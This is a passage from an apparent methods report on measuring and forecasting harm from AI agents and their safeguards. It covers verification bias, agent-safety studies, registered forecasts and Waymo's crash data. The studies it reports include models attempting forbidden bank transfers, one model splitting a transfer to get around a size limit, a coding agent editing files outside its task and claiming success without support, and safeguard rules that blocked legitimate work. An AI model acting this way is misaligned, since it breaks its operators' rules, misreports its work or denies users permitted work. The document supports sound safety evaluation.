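| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
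| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. The last column is based on the assumption that, within each row, patients who had a biopsy are typical of those who didn't. On that assumption, the scan detects 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

The company could make the same mistake with the flag it used to sample its logs. Without the design weights, the flag seems to have caught 98% of harmful sessions (40 of 41), but its estimated recall is 29%.

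Verification bias is common in studies of medical tests. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals, and another that found it in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease. The bias arises because doctors order further tests mainly for patients whose first results look bad, which *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* calls "good clinical practice but a bad starting point for diagnostic research". Reviewers who read only the AI sessions that raised alarms have the same problem, because they can learn how many alarms are false but not how many harmful sessions raised no alarm.

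Weighting does not fully solve the problem. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies* finds that the usual corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives. The company's sample contained only one, so its estimate of 29% is very uncertain.

Once a safeguard blocks an action, nobody can observe whether that action would have done harm, a problem the scan does not have. To find out, the company can copy the environment at that point and let the action run in the copy. This would also show when the safeguard had blocked something harmless.

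### Fewer completed harms, same model

A safeguard can reduce completed harm without changing what the model tries to do. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, studied this in a simulated bank. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, received requests to move money under a rule against transferring more than $1,000 or splitting a large transfer into smaller ones.

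Each model received the same requests in three settings. In one, it could only reply in text. In the other two, it had a transfer tool, which either carried out and recorded forbidden transfers or blocked them. Without tools, Llama never gave advice that broke the rule, so a safety test based only on text would have found no violations. With tools, it broke or tried to break the rule in 12% to 85% of runs, depending on how the request was worded.

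On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs when the environment blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of runs when the environment permitted them. Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as the share of unsafe attempts that the environment stopped. That does not follow, because the environment stopped no transfers in the runs used to calculate the completion rate.

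A simpler explanation for the exact halving may be that the rates combine both settings. The design had 50 runs per setting, but the paper gives 100 as the number of runs behind these rates. If Llama tried to break the rule in 41 of the 50 runs in each setting, and the block stopped every attempt it faced, then 82 of the 100 runs would contain an attempt and 41 would contain a completed violation. The model would then have been equally inclined to break the rule in both settings.

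The company should count attempted harm as well as completed harm. Suppose one release attempts 20 harmful deletions per million sessions and the safeguard stops half of them, while another attempts 200 and the safeguard stops 95%. Both complete 10 per million sessions. But if the safeguard fails for a day, the second release will complete ten times as many harmful deletions as the first.

Yu and colleagues also give an example of harm by another route. In the permitting setting, one model handled a request for $2,000 by making two transfers of $1,000. A filter that checked only the size of each transfer would have allowed both. The requests were stress tests, so the paper's rates do not show how often either behaviour would occur in ordinary banking.

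### Interventions that make things worse

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) counted both the good and bad effects of a safeguard on a coding agent. Their system turns records of past failures into 15 rules and adds the relevant ones to the agent's instructions, but it cannot block anything. They tested it on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 100 tasks that were not used to write the rules. Each task contained one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

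Runs with abnormal behaviour, such as changing files outside the task or claiming an unsupported success, fell from 207 of 300 to 80 of 300. Reviewers also judged what the rules had done in each of the 300 runs that used them:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, with no gain in safety | 25 |
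| New abnormal behaviour | 6 |
| New abnormal behaviour and legitimate work lost | 1 |

The rules clearly did more good than harm on these tasks. The counts of 129 gains and 32 adverse effects are less exact than they look, because the agent varies from run to run even without the rules, and the reviewers could tell which runs had used them. The tasks also all used the same code repository, and each contained a trap.

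Live sessions rarely contain a trap, so side effects matter much more there. The rules introduced abnormal behaviour in 7 of 300 runs (2.3%). Suppose the invented company's safeguard caused new harm at a hundredth of that rate, for example by stopping the agent halfway through moving a folder. In a million sessions, it would cause about 230 harmful events, offsetting more than half of the 407 it would prevent at 58% efficacy.

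In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found a case in which intervening did more harm than good. They trained a small critic model to predict, during a run, whether an agent would fail its task. In 94% of comparisons between a failing run and a successful one, the critic gave the failing run the higher risk score. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

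On a set of questions that require several facts, the agent using MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and at most 38.5% with it. The agent using GLM-4.7 lost between zero and four percentage points. These figures measure task success, but the same thing can happen with harm.

Let $p$ be the failure rate without the critic, $r$ the share of failures that intervention turns into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. The change in the success rate is

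$$p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

so intervention helps only if $p > d/(r+d)$. In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed about 89% of the time, $r$ was about 12% and $d$ about 56%. The threshold was therefore about 82%, and intervention should have helped. It did, raising success by up to 2.8 percentage points in the main results for the full set of 202 tasks.

Even with perfect predictions of which runs would fail, intervening would have raised success on the questions by only four to eight percentage points. Another agent succeeded 57% of the time with no interruptions, 51% with the critic at its usual setting, and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate as the critic's. Nearly all the damage came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent was often already on its way to a correct answer.

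Zhang cites the study as evidence that acting on accurate single-step predictions may not help. Zhang also warns that counts such as $r$ and $d$ are partly due to chance. If an agent succeeded at random on 11% of tasks and the intervention did nothing, 89% of its successes would still become failures on a second run. The net change in success is a fair estimate of the intervention's effect, but the company should not apply $r$ and $d$ from one set of tasks to another with a different failure rate.

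Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the intervention, before any release. With a pilot of that size, the invented company could find out whether the safeguard ruins a lot of ordinary work. It could not measure the effect on deletions, because they occur in only 0.07% of sessions. To measure that effect, the company needs branched replays from risky starting points and, after release, a randomised live comparison.

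### Absolute and relative reductions

An absolute reduction is the difference between two rates, while a relative reduction is that difference as a share of the original rate. Dai and Wang's rules cut the share of abnormal runs from 69.0% to 26.7%, an absolute reduction of 42.3 percentage points and a relative reduction of 61%.

The absolute reduction cannot hold in a service where only 0.07% of sessions are harmful. The relative reduction might hold if the safeguard stops the same share of each kind of harm, the mix of harms stays the same, and the safeguard causes little new harm. The relative reduction is therefore usually the better figure to use for prediction when the base rate changes.

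Different relative measures give different results when the original rate is very high. In a per-run rate, a run with five abnormal actions counts the same as a run with one, so removing four of the five does not change the rate. The table applies Dai and Wang's result to a service with 70 harmful sessions per 100,000, only to show how much the choice of measure matters.

| Quantity assumed to carry over | Forecast per 100,000 sessions | Relative reduction |
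|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the shares of runs affected | 27 | 61% |
| Ratio of events per run, if events are independent | 19 | 74% |
| Ratio of the odds | 11 | 84% |

When harm is rare in both settings, all three ratios are almost equal. A company that wants to apply a measured relative reduction to live use should therefore avoid measuring it only on tasks where most runs fail. If it has no choice, it should report the range.

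A change in the base rate can also change how well each step of the safeguard works. If harm becomes rarer because the new model no longer makes blatant mistakes, the remaining cases will be subtler, and the safeguard will catch a smaller share of them. Reviewers will also see fewer real alarms among the same number of false ones. Both changes would make the relative reduction in harm smaller in live use than in the test.

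The managers still need absolute numbers to decide whether the safeguard is worth using. If its efficacy stays at 58%, it prevents about 407 harmful sessions a month when 70 in every 100,000 sessions would be harmful without it, but only about six when the rate is 1 in 100,000. It raises about 5,000 false alarms a month in both cases. The rate of 70 comes from the old model's logs, so the safeguard may not be worth using if the new model would do much less harm without it.

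## Registering the forecast and checking it after release

The hypothetical company uses its logs, replays and pilot runs to forecast that the new release, with the safeguard on, will do harm in 40 of every 100,000 sessions, down from 70 under the old configuration. If the company keeps this forecast private until the live results arrive, it could claim success by picking the best two weeks, rewording the grader's instructions, or deciding that 15 harmful sessions are "close to" the nine it expected. Medical researchers guard against this by preregistering their trials, which means filing their hypotheses and methods in a time-stamped public registry before anyone sees the outcomes.

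### What to register

| Item | Invented company's entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Harmful sessions per 100,000, with the new model and the safeguard on, in a random 5% of traffic |
| Graders | The model grader's instructions and the reviewers' written rule, both frozen |
| Forecast and interval | 40, with a 95% interval of 20 to 80 |
| Measurement window | Sessions in the first 14 days, plus 30 days for customers to report damage |
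| Comparison forecasts | 70 (the old configuration's rate) and 310 (the weighted result of the 500 test tasks) |
| Scoring rule | Binomial log-likelihood |
| Stopping rule | Halt at 16 confirmed harmful sessions, or at one deleted production database |
| Changes that end the forecast's validity | A new model version, system prompt, tool or safeguard setting, or whole-disk access in more than 6% of sessions |

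The interval has to allow for both chance and error in the forecast rate. Even if the true rate were exactly 40, a trial of 23,300 sessions could easily produce anywhere from 4 to 16 harmful sessions. OpenAI's replay forecasts were also typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and sometimes by much more. The company's interval allows for a factor of two in either direction.

Comparison forecasts, such as repeating last month's rate, show whether the replays made the forecast more accurate. Even if they did not, the replays may have found new problems.

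Developers change live systems often, so a company that misses its forecast can nearly always find some change to blame. By listing the relevant changes in advance, as in the last row of the table, the company commits to accepting a miss if none of them happens. If it edits the system prompt on day five, it should score the first four days against the forecast and register a new forecast for the remaining days.

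### Scoring a forecast

OpenAI scored its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the binomial negative log-likelihood. If the forecast rate is $p$, and $K$ of $N$ sessions turn out to be harmful, the loss per session is

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\left[K\ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

A lower loss means that the forecast gave the actual result a higher probability. Forecasters get the lowest loss on average by stating the true rate, so they gain nothing by overstating or understating it. A forecast of zero has an infinite loss if even one event occurs, which is one reason to add half an event to each count before turning it into a forecast.

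Suppose nine of the company's 23,300 trial sessions are harmful. That result is about seven times as probable at the forecast rate of 40 as at the old rate of 70, so the forecast scores better. The forecast scores better for any count up to 12, and the old rate does for 13 or more. By chance, the old rate will score better 15% of the time even if the true rate is 40, and the forecast will score better 17% of the time even if the true rate is 70.

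### OpenAI's registration for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues filed their first registration on 6 March 2026 with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They specified in advance the categories of misbehaviour, the scoring rule, the tests, and a measurement window from day 7 to day 21 after release. They say they filed before GPT-5.4 came out, but their live data run from 12 to 26 March, which would put the release on 5 March, a day before the filing. Time zones may explain the difference.

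Besides predicting that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear above a stated rate, they registered two comparisons. They expected the simulation to beat a forecast that repeated GPT-5.2's live rates in all 20 categories. They also expected it to beat forecasts from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of hard prompts, in the nine categories those prompts cover.

Each prediction was tested by subtracting the rival forecast's loss from the simulation's loss in every category and averaging the differences. If neither forecast were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore tries every possible combination of signs, and the p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as strongly as the real data do.

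After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic and then filed new forecasts on 20 April. It left the categories, window, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests unchanged. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. While analysing them, the team found and corrected two mistakes in the inputs for the rival forecasts.

| Version of the forecasts | Lower loss than GPT-5.2's rates | p | Lower loss than Challenging Prompts | p |
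|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first filing | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

In the corrected analysis, the simulation's average loss was slightly higher than the average loss from assuming nothing would change, although the simulation had the lower loss in 11 categories.

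### What the amendment and the corrections do to the evidence

Under the April amendment, the outcomes still could not influence the forecasts, which is the main benefit of registration. But the amendment changed what the study tests, because OpenAI could not have used the April forecasts when deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 in March. The March forecasts are the best evidence of how useful the method was for that decision, and they did not convincingly beat either rival. The April forecasts are better evidence of how the improved simulation might perform for a later model.

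Readers also have to trust that the team was blind in practice. GPT-5.4 had been in public use for more than six weeks by then, so the team could have learned something about its behaviour from colleagues or user complaints without opening the outcome data. Williams and colleagues do not report that this happened, but a registry's timestamp can't rule it out.

One of the corrected mistakes was a typing error. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's live rate turned out to be 322.3, so the error made repeating the old rate, a fairly good forecast, look very poor. It also made the simulation appear better on average than repeating the old rates. Recalculating the loss for this category accounts for the whole change in the average between the second and third rows of the first comparison.

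The other mistake was in the code that produced the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Both corrections strengthened the rivals and left the simulation's forecasts unchanged, so it would be hard to accuse the team of adjusting the analysis to get a better result. Even so, the p-value of 0.047 is not confirmatory, as Williams and colleagues point out. In a confirmatory test, researchers fix every part before seeing the outcomes. Knowing the results can affect how hard they look for mistakes and when they stop looking. The p-value is also only just below 0.05. Nine categories have 512 possible combinations of signs, of which 24 favoured the simulation at least as strongly as the real data did, and two more would have pushed the p-value above 0.05.

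The April p-value of 0.006 is no better as evidence, because it came from a comparison with a faulty alternative. The simulation probably forecasts better than hard prompts, but confirming this would take a second registered release.

The invented company could avoid both kinds of mistake by registering the analysis script along with the forecast. The script should read the old rates from the database so nobody has to type them. The company should also run the script on an earlier release whose outcomes it already knows.

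A company should also consider how its forecast is scored, because the rule used here gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's forecast for concealed uncertainty was too high by a factor of 1.4 (339 per 100,000 against a live rate of 247), and its forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 (1.3 against 4.6). Yet the first error added more than five times as much to the loss as the second. Williams and colleagues care more about large ratios than about absolute differences, but they found ratios awkward to test statistically. A company that worries most about rare, severe harm could register a separate score for those categories.

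### Steps between replay and full release

Between replays and full release, the company can use shadow running, in which the new system receives a copy of each live request but its output never reaches the user. A coding agent also needs a copy of the customer's files, which is much easier to make when the request arrives than to rebuild months later. Shadow running uses the current mix of requests and can use the same servers and settings as the live service, which removes some of the set-up errors that spoiled OpenAI's replay forecasts. Its main limitation is that it can't show how users would react to the new agent's work, because they never see it.

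The next step is a limited release, often called a canary, in which the company gives the new system to a small share of users and can quickly withdraw it. Zhao and colleagues arrange these steps in an evaluation ladder. They designed it for AI agents that run online services, but it also suits the coding agent.

| Step | What the agent works on | What the invented company could claim |
|---|---|---|
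| Static data | Written tasks | How often the agent fails those tasks |
| Replay | Recorded sessions | What it would probably have done in those sessions |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment with working tools | Whether it deletes files there, and whether the company can restore them |
| Shadow running | Live requests, with no effect on users | How it handles current requests when nobody sees its work |
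| Limited release | Live requests from a few users | How often it does harm among those users |

Their rule is that "a claim may never be promoted above the highest rung actually evaluated". The rule applies to each component separately. If the company has run the safeguard live with the old model but has only replayed sessions with the new one, its evidence about the new model is still replay evidence.

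The rule works better as a limit on wording. Taken literally, it would forbid forecasts, which are always about a step nobody has reached yet. After a replay, the company can say that it predicts 40 harmful sessions per 100,000 and list its assumptions, but it can't say that the rate is 40. A higher step also isn't better evidence for every purpose. For example, OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update used live users but did not measure sycophancy.

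Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services, and found only two that could change a service on their own. Neither had evidence from a controlled comparison of live outcomes. In the wider literature they reviewed, the only such result came from Narya, a system that chooses preventive repairs from a small fixed set. Zhao and colleagues explain that systems with more authority have less evidence behind them because testing an action live exposes users to the errors that the test is meant to measure.

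They also treat approval as temporary. If the tools change, or staff have to override or reverse the agent's actions more often, the system should go back to shadow running until new evidence justifies another release.

### A limited release of the invented agent

Over two weeks, 5% of the company's traffic comes to about 23,300 sessions. At the forecast rate of 40 per 100,000, about nine of them would be harmful. The company needs to choose the number of harmful sessions at which it will halt the release. A lower number makes false stops more likely but missed problems less likely.

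| Halt at | Chance of a false stop if the rate is 40 | Chance of a stop if the rate is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 harmful sessions | 9% | 89% |
| 16 harmful sessions | 3% | 76% |
| 19 harmful sessions | 0.4% | 50% |

With the registered limit of 16, the company has about a one in four chance of missing a doubled rate. In full release, a doubled rate would mean 800 harmful sessions a month instead of 400, whereas a false stop would cause a delay of a few weeks. A limit of 14 may therefore be better.

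Because the count can only rise, the company can check it every day without increasing the chance of a false stop. Daily checks would increase that chance if the company halted whenever the rate so far looked high, since two harmful sessions on the first morning could be enough to trigger a halt.

These percentages assume that harmful sessions occur independently. If they come in pairs, because each affected customer has two, the chance of a false stop at 16 rises from 3% to 10%. The percentages also assume that reviewers find every harmful session. If reviewers find only half, a doubled rate will produce about nine confirmed cases, the number the company expected, and the company will stop only 3% of the time. The company should therefore base the limit on the number of cases its reviewers are likely to confirm. If the command logs are complete, reviewers can skip sessions with no write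 or delete command, which leaves about 2,600 to read.

The trial is good at detecting a disastrous release, but it is too small to show that the release is an improvement. Nine harmful sessions in 23,300 give a 95% interval of 18 to 73 per 100,000, which includes the old rate of 70. The trial provides even weaker evidence about rarer events. If the agent deletes no production database during the trial, the true rate could still be as high as 129 deletions in a month with a million sessions.

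### Randomised comparison

The limited release also does not measure how well the safeguard works, because every session in it has the safeguard on. To measure that, the company has to turn the safeguard off for a random group of customers. It should randomize by customer rather than by session, because a customer's sessions often share files, and someone who has lost work in one session will probably be more careful in the next.

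Suppose the safeguard's efficacy is 58%, so that a rate of 40 with it on implies 95 with it off. Two groups of 23,300 sessions would have about 9 and 22 harmful sessions, and the 95% interval for efficacy would be roughly 10% to 80%. Half a million sessions in each group would narrow the interval to about 50% to 64%. But the unprotected group would have about 276 harmful sessions that the safeguard could have prevented, and the company might reasonably refuse to run such a test.

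If the company can't upgrade every customer on the same day, it can upgrade them in random order and compare those who already have the new release with those still waiting. Nobody goes without protection for longer than they would have anyway. This comparison measures the effect of the whole release, including the new model. To learn about the safeguard alone, the company can run the blocked actions on copies of the customers' files.

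A simple before-and-after comparison would be a poor substitute, because customers' work and rates of misbehaviour can both change from month to month.

### What live driving added to Waymo's simulations

Besides its simulation of past fatal crashes, Waymo has published a live record of 271.3 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the latest rates as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Over the whole distance, that amounts to about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023.

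Unlike the simulation, the live record includes any new kinds of crash that automated driving might cause, and it reflects how often Waymo cars get into dangerous situations. In the simulation, Waymo's software avoided none of the three crashes in which another vehicle struck it from behind. On real roads, other vehicles hit Waymo cars from behind 40% less often than they hit cars driven by humans, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). Waymo's cars may drive in a way that makes these situations less likely to arise, although differences in traffic could also contribute.

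The live record on the most serious crashes is still thin. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, or 55 fewer, which implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is treated as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report, so three late reports of such crashes would lower the estimate to about 90%. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that there are too few miles to measure deaths separately. The total is less than 3% of the 10 billion miles that Waymo's earlier study cited as necessary. The simulation therefore remains important evidence about fatal crashes.

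### Disputes over the human comparison

Nobody has randomly assigned trips to Waymo cars and human drivers, so the comparison depends on how well Waymo matches the two. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, builds human crash rates from public records and compares them with Waymo's by type of crash. Waymo limits the human data to passenger vehicles on the types of road its own cars use, leaves out freeways, and weights each area by how much its cars drive there. The weighting uses the same reweighting formula as before, with parts of a city as the strata.

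Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are usually higher late at night, so the comparison understates the advantage of Waymo's cars if they do more of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do less.

Crash reporting also differs between the two groups, because companies have to report even minor contact, while people often don't report a crash at all. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82% with it.

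In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at IIHS, an institute that American car insurers support, reviewed 736 reported crashes of automated vehicles from several companies. They judged that a typical driver would have told the police about only 22% of them. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles, which is a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. This result depends on the researchers' judgement, much as an AI test result depends on the grader. If they had counted twice as many Waymo crashes as reportable, Waymo's rate would have been 36% below that of human drivers.

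The IIHS study found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the study covered few miles. Waymo's own figures up to March 2026 show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 79% fewer in Austin. The studies don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and count different crashes, but anyone who quotes a reduction for one city should state which crashes it covers.

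Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. On this view, the result may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are now. Both comparisons are reasonable, but they measure different things. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis needs Waymo's comparison, while someone asking whether the software drives better than an attentive person in a new car needs the critics'.

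Empty cars also lower the injury rate per mile without any improvement in driving, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California had no passenger. A passenger's trip also causes the empty miles before and after it. If half the miles in all five areas were empty, Waymo would have about 1.34 injury crashes for every million miles with a passenger, about 64% below the human rate of 3.77.

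Outsiders can argue about these details because Waymo publishes its mileage and crash data. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because the others do not release their driverless mileage. Waymo (2025) also keeps release notes that explain each change to its data and methods, with links to earlier versions. The invented company could keep similar notes for its monthly harm rate, so that readers don't attribute a drop to a safer agent when it was caused by a new grader.

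### Harms that the live count misses

Live measurement can also miss problems, because it covers only the events that someone chose to count. Yarin and Anand (2026), who worked on passenger safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything.

*Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), an opinion article by a climate campaigner, lists several such failures. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some illegally passed stopped school buses. In May 2026 it withdrew its cars from freeways because they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. In November, California barred them from every freeway in the state after three more entered a closed section. A car that passes a school bus without hitting a child does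 not add to the crash rate, and Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways.

The invented company's count of deleted files has the same weakness. It would miss an agent that sent a customer's password to the wrong person, or a deletion that the customer discovered a year later. The company could look for harms not on its list by having auditors read 1,000 randomly chosen live sessions each month. If the auditors recognise every new kind of harm they see, they have a 95% chance of finding one that occurs in 0.3% of sessions (3,000 sessions a month at this company). The company would have to rely on larger automated audits and customers' complaints to find rarer harms.
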